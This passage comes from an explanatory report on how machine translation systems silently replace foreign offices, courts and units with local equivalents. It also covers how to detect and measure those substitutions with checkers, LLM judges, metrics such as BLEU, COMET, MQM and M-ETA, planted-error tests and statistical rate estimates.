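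A simple program is better than a language model at finding errors like these. Oksanen wrote a rule check that compares the numbers and units in the two texts, and it found every planted change to either. It also raised a false alarm on 38% of harmless edits, such as a different thousands separator. The program doesn't convert units, so it would also flag a correct "81 hektar", and somebody has to check the conversion.

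Oksanen also trained the same small model as a judge, giving it pairs of texts with and without planted errors. It found 91% of the errors in the test, up from 19% before training, but it never noticed when a bolt's tightening torque changed from "Nm" to "N", a type of change not included in its training. On real Finnish translations, 19 of the 20 alerts that Oksanen checked were false, mostly because Finnish expresses obligations and negation differently. None of the planted errors replaced an office or a court, so we can infer little from the 91% about how the model would handle "mayor".

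A judge may do better if the checker asks about each item on the list separately. The question "What does a Landrat do, what does a mayor do, and are they the same office?" requires the model to compare the two, whereas "Mark the errors in this translation" leaves it to notice that "mayor" needs attention. CanMT's multiple-choice results suggest that models can often identify the right meaning of a term they would translate badly, though nobody has tested this way of checking. The answers still need to be confirmed with an official source.

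### Checking without the source language

A checker who can't read the source can do more than the museum visitors did. In a German text, the checker can pick out the nouns by their capital letters. For other languages, a second AI system can list the items without seeing the translation. The checker can then look up each one on a bilingual official page, compare every number and unit, and search the English for suspicious references to institutions from the reader's own country, such as "Crown Court" in a story about Potsdam.

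Errors in ordinary-looking words are much harder to catch. DeepL translated *Rechtsstreit*, a general word for legal proceedings, as *riita-asia*. A checker with no German might not think to look up the word, and a bilingual dictionary could easily seem to confirm the Finnish. A word's meaning can also depend on where it is used. Someone who has learnt that a Landrat heads a district will approve "district administrator" in an article from Basel-Landschaft, where the Landrat is the parliament. A custom such as the flower grave in *Dream of the Red Chamber* appears on no official page, and its meaning depends on the rest of the novel.

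To save money, the checker can send a translator only the few highest-ranked items, each with its sentence and its purpose, instead of paying for a review of the whole document. This won't find errors that aren't on the list, so a contract or a piece of evidence still needs a full reading by someone who knows both languages. If no translator is available before a deadline, the checker can put the original word in the text in brackets, with a note that nobody has confirmed the English.

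## Measuring how often a system substitutes terms

A user can check one translation to decide whether to rely on it. Choosing between two systems, or testing whether a new instruction helps, requires measuring the share of terms for foreign offices, courts, customs and units that a system silently replaces. The usual quality scores don't measure this, and some barely change when the error occurs.

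### Why an average score hides the error

BLEU compares a translation with a reference translation by counting matching runs of one, two, three and four words. If $p_n$ is the share of the translation's $n$-word runs that also occur in the reference, a translation of the right length scores

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

If a 25-word sentence matches its reference exactly, except that it has "mayor" in the middle where the reference has "Landrat", its BLEU score is 89. This is because 24 of its 25 words match, as do 22 of 24 word pairs, 20 of 23 triples and 18 of 22 four-word sequences. In a 1,000-word article, the same mistake leaves a score of 99.7. A faithful translation worded differently from the reference would score far lower.

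COMET, a trained neural scorer, handles different wording better, but it also gives only one score for a whole sentence. Conia, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs*, tested how much that score depends on names. They collected short English questions about things whose names differ between languages, such as *The Catcher in the Rye*, which is *Il Giovane Holden* in Italian, and had systems translate them into ten languages. Alongside BLEU and COMET, they reported M-ETA, the percentage of names translated correctly. They also let some systems look up names in a database.

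| System | BLEU | COMET | M-ETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.9 | 82.1 | 25.3 |
| NLLB-200 | 39.5 | 81.9 | 17.9 |
| mBART-50 (an NMT system) | 36.1 | 79.8 | 12.2 |
| mBART-50 with the look-up | 44.1 | 79.7 | 39.1 |

The look-up more than tripled the share of names that mBART-50 got right, while its COMET score fell by a tenth of a point. These systems are old now, but people still use COMET to compare new systems.

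*Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project covering 1,600 languages, found the same pattern by manually comparing automatic metric scores with human judgements. When a system mistranslated only the key word, the metrics often scored the sentence much higher than people did, because nearly everything else in it was correct.

Han and colleagues measured how well automatic metrics match human judgments of culture-specific items in CulT-Eval, their benchmark of 7,959 Chinese–English examples. Human annotators judged only whether each translation conveyed the cultural expression, and the researchers correlated those judgments with each metric's scores. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, COMET reached 44.5, BLEU 30.2 and a reference-free version of MetricX 24.6. One translation that the annotators rejected scored 0.83 on COMET, while one they accepted scored 0.64.

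All four metrics in this comparison penalised omission, but none reliably penalised overly literal translation or added explanation. BLEU missed neutralisation, and COMET partly penalised it. The summary leaves out mis-substitution, the category closest to a silent localisation error. The metrics would probably score it much like neutralisation, since both leave the rest of the sentence intact, but this is a guess.

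### When the reference is wrong

Scoring against a reference also rewards any substitution that the human translator made, so the quality of the references matters.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined the quality of human reference translations using annotations from WMT, a yearly machine translation conference. WMT's annotators mark the human reference as if it were another system's entry. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, no human reference came first in any of the three pairs, and the four references finished second, sixth, eighth and ninth. Across the three years, between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair.

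Three of these data sets label wrong names separately. Wrong names made up 2.6% of the reference errors in English–Russian, 7.4% in English–Spanish and 14.7% in Hebrew–English. Of the segments with a wrong name, 87% had exactly one. The label covers every kind of wrong name, so it can't be used to calculate a rate for substitutions.

Kim and colleagues then corrupted good references in seven ways to test whether the metrics could detect the changes. In one, GPT-5.5 replaced names with others of the same type, so that a painting by Vicente Siso became one by Pablo Picasso. The translation being scored stayed the same. A sound metric should score it higher against the clean reference, and the table shows how often each metric scored it higher against the corrupted one.

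| Metric | Preferred the corrupted reference | Same, when the fewest names changed | Pairs of systems that swapped places, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF (shared letter sequences) | 98% | 100% | 6 to 8 |
| BERTScore | 95% | 98% | 5 to 7 |
| UniTE | 65% | 77% | 4 or 5 |
| xCOMET | 27% | 38% | 2 or 3 |
| MetricX-24 | 23% | 30% | 1 to 3 |

The learned metrics did worst when the fewest names were changed, and errors in real references usually involve only a few names. The last column comes from ranking nine translation systems against clean references and then against corrupted ones. Even the best metric reversed the order of at least one pair of systems in every language.

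The chrF result needs some caution. A wrong name in the reference ought to lower a correct translation's score, because fewer characters match, but the score rose by 43 points on average. A swapped name can't cause that rise alone, so the corrupted references probably resembled the translations in other ways, which may have inflated the other metrics' figures too.

A test on naturally occurring errors gives weaker support. For 288 English–German segments, Kim and colleagues scored one human translation, which had no marked errors, against another. Where the second translation was also clean, chrF's correlation with the human scores was 0.14. Where it contained errors, the correlation was −0.16, so chrF tended to give higher scores to segments that humans rated lower. MetricX-24's correlation hardly changed, from 0.26 to 0.24.

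Comparing a metric's score with that of a related metric that ignores the reference doesn't expose the problem. For xCOMET, the gap between the two scores was no better than guessing at detecting swapped names. Anyone scoring against a reference should therefore treat it as one more translation, and check its offices, courts and units against the source before using it. Otherwise a small difference in score between two good systems may show only which one translates more like the human translator.

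### Measures that look at the term

MQM annotation is the most detailed way to examine a translation, and the most expensive. An annotator reads the source and the translation together and marks the exact words where something is wrong. The error types form a tree. Its accuracy branch includes terminology, mistranslation, omission, addition and untranslated text, and its fluency branch includes grammar, spelling and style. With the weights that Riihimäki used on the Finnish press release, which are also WMT's usual ones, a text of $N$ segments with $c$ critical, $m$ major and $s$ minor errors has a penalty of

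$$\frac{25c + 5m + s}{N}$$

A neutral mark costs nothing, and a lower penalty is better.

MQM has no category for substitution. The annotation guidelines in *TailNLG* (2026), which use a short version of MQM's categories, put the use of domain-specific terms under "terminology" and wrongly translated names under "mistranslation", so "mayor" for *Landrat* could go under either. *TERMJUDGE* (2026) reports that in a set of biomedical texts annotated by professional translators, 21.7% of 13,200 translated terms overlapped with a marked error. Only about a fifth of those had the terminology label, so counting by that label would have missed most of them. MQM can measure substitutions if annotators have a separate label for them, with a written definition.

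Other measures check the term against a list. Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Machine Translation with Cultural Awareness*, introduced CSI-Match, which takes a translation $S$ and a set $T$ of accepted renderings of the culture-specific item, drawn from Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. It looks for the stretch of words in the translation that comes closest to any accepted rendering:

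$$\text{CSI-Match} = \max_{t \in T}\;\max_{s \text{ in } S}\; 100\,\bigl(1 - d(t,s)\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the number of letter additions, deletions or changes needed to turn $s$ into $t$, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Yao and colleagues allowed near matches because a reasonable adaptation may differ slightly from the listed form. On 200 English–Chinese translations, CSI-Match correlated at 88.7 with a native speaker's accuracy judgements, compared with 77.8 for COMET and 77.0 for exact matching.

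This measure rewards similar spelling even when the meaning differs. If the only accepted rendering of *Landgericht* is "regional court", "national court" scores 79 because only three of the 14 characters differ, while leaving the German word untranslated scores below 30. The list of accepted renderings is also missing where it matters most, for terms with no settled translation, which a system has to improvise. Yao and colleagues found accepted renderings for only 3,029 of their 6,948 sentences.

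For those terms they proposed another measure, in which a person or GPT-4o chooses whichever of two translations is easier to understand. In one comparison, a Chinese sentence that called polenta "cheese corn porridge" beat one that spelled out the sound of the word. That preference is fair for a recipe, but the same test would favour "mayor" as a translation of "Landrat".

M-ETA also needs a list, but it accepts only exact matches. For a translation that should contain the set of names $E$, the score is

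$$Q = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{a valid name for } e \text{ appears in the translation}\bigr]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Human annotators compiled the valid names. When Lee and colleagues compared M-ETA with their Korean annotators' verdicts, it had caught 88.7% of the translations with a wrong name. It shows that a name is wrong, but not how. An omitted name, a literal translation and a local substitute all score 0, so M-ETA can't give a substitution rate. It also checks only that a valid name is present. If the list includes "Landrat", then "the mayor (Landrat)" gets full marks.

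The metric in *TERMJUDGE* is designed to assess mismatches, not just count them. It needs the source documents, their translations and a bilingual glossary, and it checks every occurrence of each glossary concept against an expected translation. This is the glossary's translation or, if the glossary has none, the one the system used most often in the document, provided that a language model accepts it. A match gets no penalty. For a mismatch, the model assigns one of 13 error labels or finds no error. If it finds no error, it also judges whether the variation fits the rest of the document. The score is the average penalty per occurrence.

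The label "wrong related term" covers a real term from the field that names a neighbouring concept. For example, "tremor" in a geology text becomes *tremblement de terre*, French for "earthquake". Translating *Landrat* as "mayor" is the same kind of mistake. This error loses 1 point, the lowest penalty for any error label, while leaving a term untranslated loses 4 if an established equivalent exists. If the glossary lists "district administrator", a system that kept "Landrat" could therefore lose four times as many points as one that wrote "mayor". The weights follow severity ratings made for scientific articles, where a neighbouring term may do little harm. They would need changing for legal or official texts.

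The fallback for missing glossary entries can also miss errors. If a system wrongly writes "mayor" throughout a document, "mayor" becomes the expected translation, and the error goes undetected unless the language model rejects that translation.

Still, judging terms separately revealed an improvement that a general score missed. When the researchers added glossary terms to the prompts for translating conference talks, the share of terms with a wrong equivalent fell from 18.6% to 9.3%. CometKiwi, a general metric that uses no reference translation, scored the version without the glossary higher in 11 of 16 comparisons.

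Han and colleagues replaced the list with a written explanation of each item. Their metric, ACRE, first has a language model check whether the translation refers to what the explanation describes. If it doesn't, the score is 0, however well the translation reads. If it does, the model scores how faithful and clear it is. ACRE's correlation with human judgement on CulT-Eval was 68.4. In a test on one system's output, removing the explanations reduced the correlation from 0.88 to 0.62, while removing the reference translations reduced it only to 0.85. So a one-sentence explanation of what a Landrat does is probably more useful for judging a translation than a human translation of the sentence.

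But somebody has to write that account for every item. Han and colleagues also treat cultural explanation that goes beyond the source as an error ("over-interpretation"). This may penalise a translator for adding a useful gloss.

### Planting errors to test the detector

A planted-error test starts with a correct translation, introduces one error, and checks whether a metric scores the altered version lower. It measures how well the metric detects the error, not how often a translation system makes it.

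*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) contains 36,476 tests of translation metrics, covering 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of difficulty. Each test has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. A metric's result is the share of tests in which it scores the good translation higher. The set closest to term substitution includes a sentence about a sister's dog, where the good translation uses "pet" and the incorrect one uses "cat". "Pet" is vague but true, like "a local official" for a Landrat, while "cat" names a different member of the same class, as "mayor" would.

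Amrhein and colleagues made some tests harder by varying how closely the good translation resembled the reference. At the easiest level, the good and incorrect translations differ only in a name, with "Garza" replacing "Madonna". At the hardest, the good translation is worded differently from the reference, and the incorrect one copies the reference except for the name. A metric that rewards shared words will score the copy higher. Another set converts 100 feet correctly to 30.5 metres and incorrectly to 100 metres. None of the sets includes a translation that replaces an office or a court with one from the reader's country.

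A newer test by Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, does include titles of rank. They changed the duke of a state into its king, alongside seven other kinds of error. They chose the kinds after three specialists had reviewed various LLMs' translations of 150 difficult passages, so the planted mistakes resemble real ones. Every metric could tell a translation from a scrambled or unrelated one, but all of them had blind spots with the subtler errors. MetricX-24 did best overall.

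They also introduced 334 changes that a good metric should tolerate, such as adding a person's name in Chinese characters in brackets. A test set for substitutions should also include acceptable changes. For example, it might pair "the district administrator" with "the mayor" as an error, and with "the district administrator (Landrat)" as an acceptable change. To be useful here, a metric must penalise the error more than the acceptable change.

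Thellmann and colleagues point out that test sets with planted errors usually label only those errors. This biases the results, because a judge that correctly flags a mistake already in the translation is scored as raising a false alarm. The people who build the set should therefore check the translations for mistakes before planting any.

### Designing a count

To find out how often a system substitutes terms, somebody has to check its output item by item. A translation agency or a newspaper could carry out the following plan in a few days.

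1. Choose documents like those the system will translate, and write down who will read the translations and why.
2. List the culture-specific items in the source texts and draw a random sample of them.
3. Write the permitted renderings of each sampled item before looking at any output.
4. Have the system translate the whole documents with its normal instructions.
5. Have two people who know both cultures classify each rendering separately, without knowing which system produced it.
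6. Have other people read only the translations and mark anything that looks wrong or out of place.
7. Rate the severity of each substitution that those readers missed.

Sampling items instead of sentences keeps the result from depending on how often the items appear in the texts. Suppose a system silently replaces 24 of 400 items, or 6%. If the items come from 500 sentences of court reports, that is one substitution in about 21 sentences. If they come from 5,000 sentences of business email, it is one in about 208, even though the system handled the items equally well.

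The permitted renderings depend on the purpose, as these examples show.

| German item | Permitted in a news report | Also permitted in a stage comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Landrat | district administrator; head of the district administration; Landrat with a gloss | mayor |
| Landgericht | regional court; a higher court; Landgericht with a gloss | Crown Court |
| 12 Hektar | 12 hectares; about 30 acres | a few fields |

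No list will be complete. If a system produces a valid translation that isn't on it, the annotators can add it, but they then have to apply the longer list to every system in the comparison.

The annotators need to recognise both the German office and the English one that replaced it. Lee and colleagues required their two annotators to have lived in both South Korea and the United States for at least five years each. Conia and colleagues recruited native speakers living where the target language is spoken, gave them an entrance test, and supplied Wikipedia pages on each item. For German court reports, the first approach is safer, since an annotator who knows only Britain may see nothing wrong with a mayor who goes to the Crown Court. The Chinese and Japanese evaluators of *Dream of the Red Chamber* paid attention to different things, which is another reason to represent both cultures.

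Because substitutions are rare, reports should give the annotators' agreement on the items that at least one of them marked, which is more informative than their agreement on all items. If two people each mark 24 of 400 items, and 16 of those items are marked by both, they agree on 96% of all items but on only half of the 32 that either marked. They should discuss the disputed items and record how they settled them. Even specialists differ on narrow questions. Two trained readers who checked Quinjica and colleagues' planted errors gave the same answer in 67% of cases.

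Step 6 separates silent substitutions from visible ones. If the annotators find 31 unlicensed substitutions and readers of the English notice seven, the other 24 are silent. Severity depends on what a reader might do as a result. A substitution that leads someone to send legal papers to the wrong court could be critical, while one that names the wrong brand of biscuit is minor.

A single average shouldn't replace the severity counts. Suppose a system makes 24 substitutions in 400 items, of which two are critical, nine major and 13 minor. With the MQM weights, that is 108 points, or 27 per 100 items. A second system with 40 minor substitutions in 400 items has 10 points per 100 items, although it substitutes more often. A publisher of novels might prefer the first system and a law firm the second, so the report should give the substitution rate and the number at each severity.

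### Working out the rate

With 24 silent substitutions in 400 items, the rate is 6.0%. Another sample of 400 would give a somewhat different figure, and a 95% interval shows roughly how different. The Wilson interval is a good choice for low rates. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ items it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

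with $z = 1.96$. Here $\hat p = 0.06$ and $n = 400$, which gives about 4.1% to 8.8%.

This assumes that the items are independent, and they rarely are. A system that writes "mayor" in the first paragraph will usually write it again in the fifth. If the sample has $k$ items from each document, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a document are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the sample is worth only

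$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent items. With ten items from each of 40 documents and $\rho = 0.2$, the 400 items are worth about 143, and the interval widens to about 3.1% to 11.2%. Taking fewer items from more documents is the cheapest remedy. Counting a repeated title once per document also helps.

Two systems are easier to compare if both translate the same items. Suppose system A makes 24 silent substitutions, system B makes 12, and both fail on eight of the same items. Then only A failed on 16 items and only B failed on four. If the systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven among those 20 items would occur by chance about once in 85 tries. This is fairly strong evidence that B is better, even though the systems' separate intervals, 4.1% to 8.8% for A and 1.7% to 5.2% for B, overlap.

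### Letting a judge do the counting

An LLM judge can check thousands of items for the price of a few hours of a translator's time, but its raw count is biased. It misses some substitutions and flags some good renderings. Its sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of real substitutions that it flags, and its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of acceptable renderings that it leaves alone. If the true rate is $p$, the share of items it flags is

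$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

The first part is correct flags and the second is false alarms. Solving for $p$ gives the corrected rate:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of items, the estimated substitution rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%. Among 1,000 items, that is about 77 substitutions, of which the judge flags about 54. It also flags about 46 items with no substitution, so nearly half of its flags are wrong.

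*TERMJUDGE* compared its metric's verdicts with human labels for 3,373 terms in geoscience articles. The humans marked 111 terms as "wrong related term" and the metric marked 282, but they agreed on only 74. The metric's count gives a rate of 8.4%, while the true rate, based on the human labels, was 3.3%. The metric's sensitivity was 67% and its specificity about 94%. Putting these into the formula corrects 8.4% to 3.3%, as it must when the same data supply all the numbers.

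Applying the correction to other texts is riskier. Of the 208 false alarms, 126 were on terms that the system had garbled, dropped or added to, so the judge had detected a real error but mislabelled it as a substitution. A better translation system garbles fewer terms, so the same judge would have a higher specificity on its output, and the old correction would make the substitution rate look too low. The judge needs to be checked again on every new system and type of text.

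For rare errors, the corrected rate depends mostly on specificity. In the example above, lowering sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.60 raises the corrected rate from 7.7% to 9.1%, while lowering specificity from 0.95 to 0.91 reduces it to 1.6%. This much uncertainty about specificity is realistic. If the judge wrongly flags ten of 200 good renderings, its estimated specificity is 95%, with a Wilson interval of about 91% to 97%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, even before allowing for uncertainty about sensitivity.

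Testing the judge on 1,000 good renderings would narrow this range considerably, and such renderings are easy to collect because they make up most of any sample. The substitutions needed to estimate sensitivity are scarcer, but planted ones can be added if they are as plausible as "mayor".
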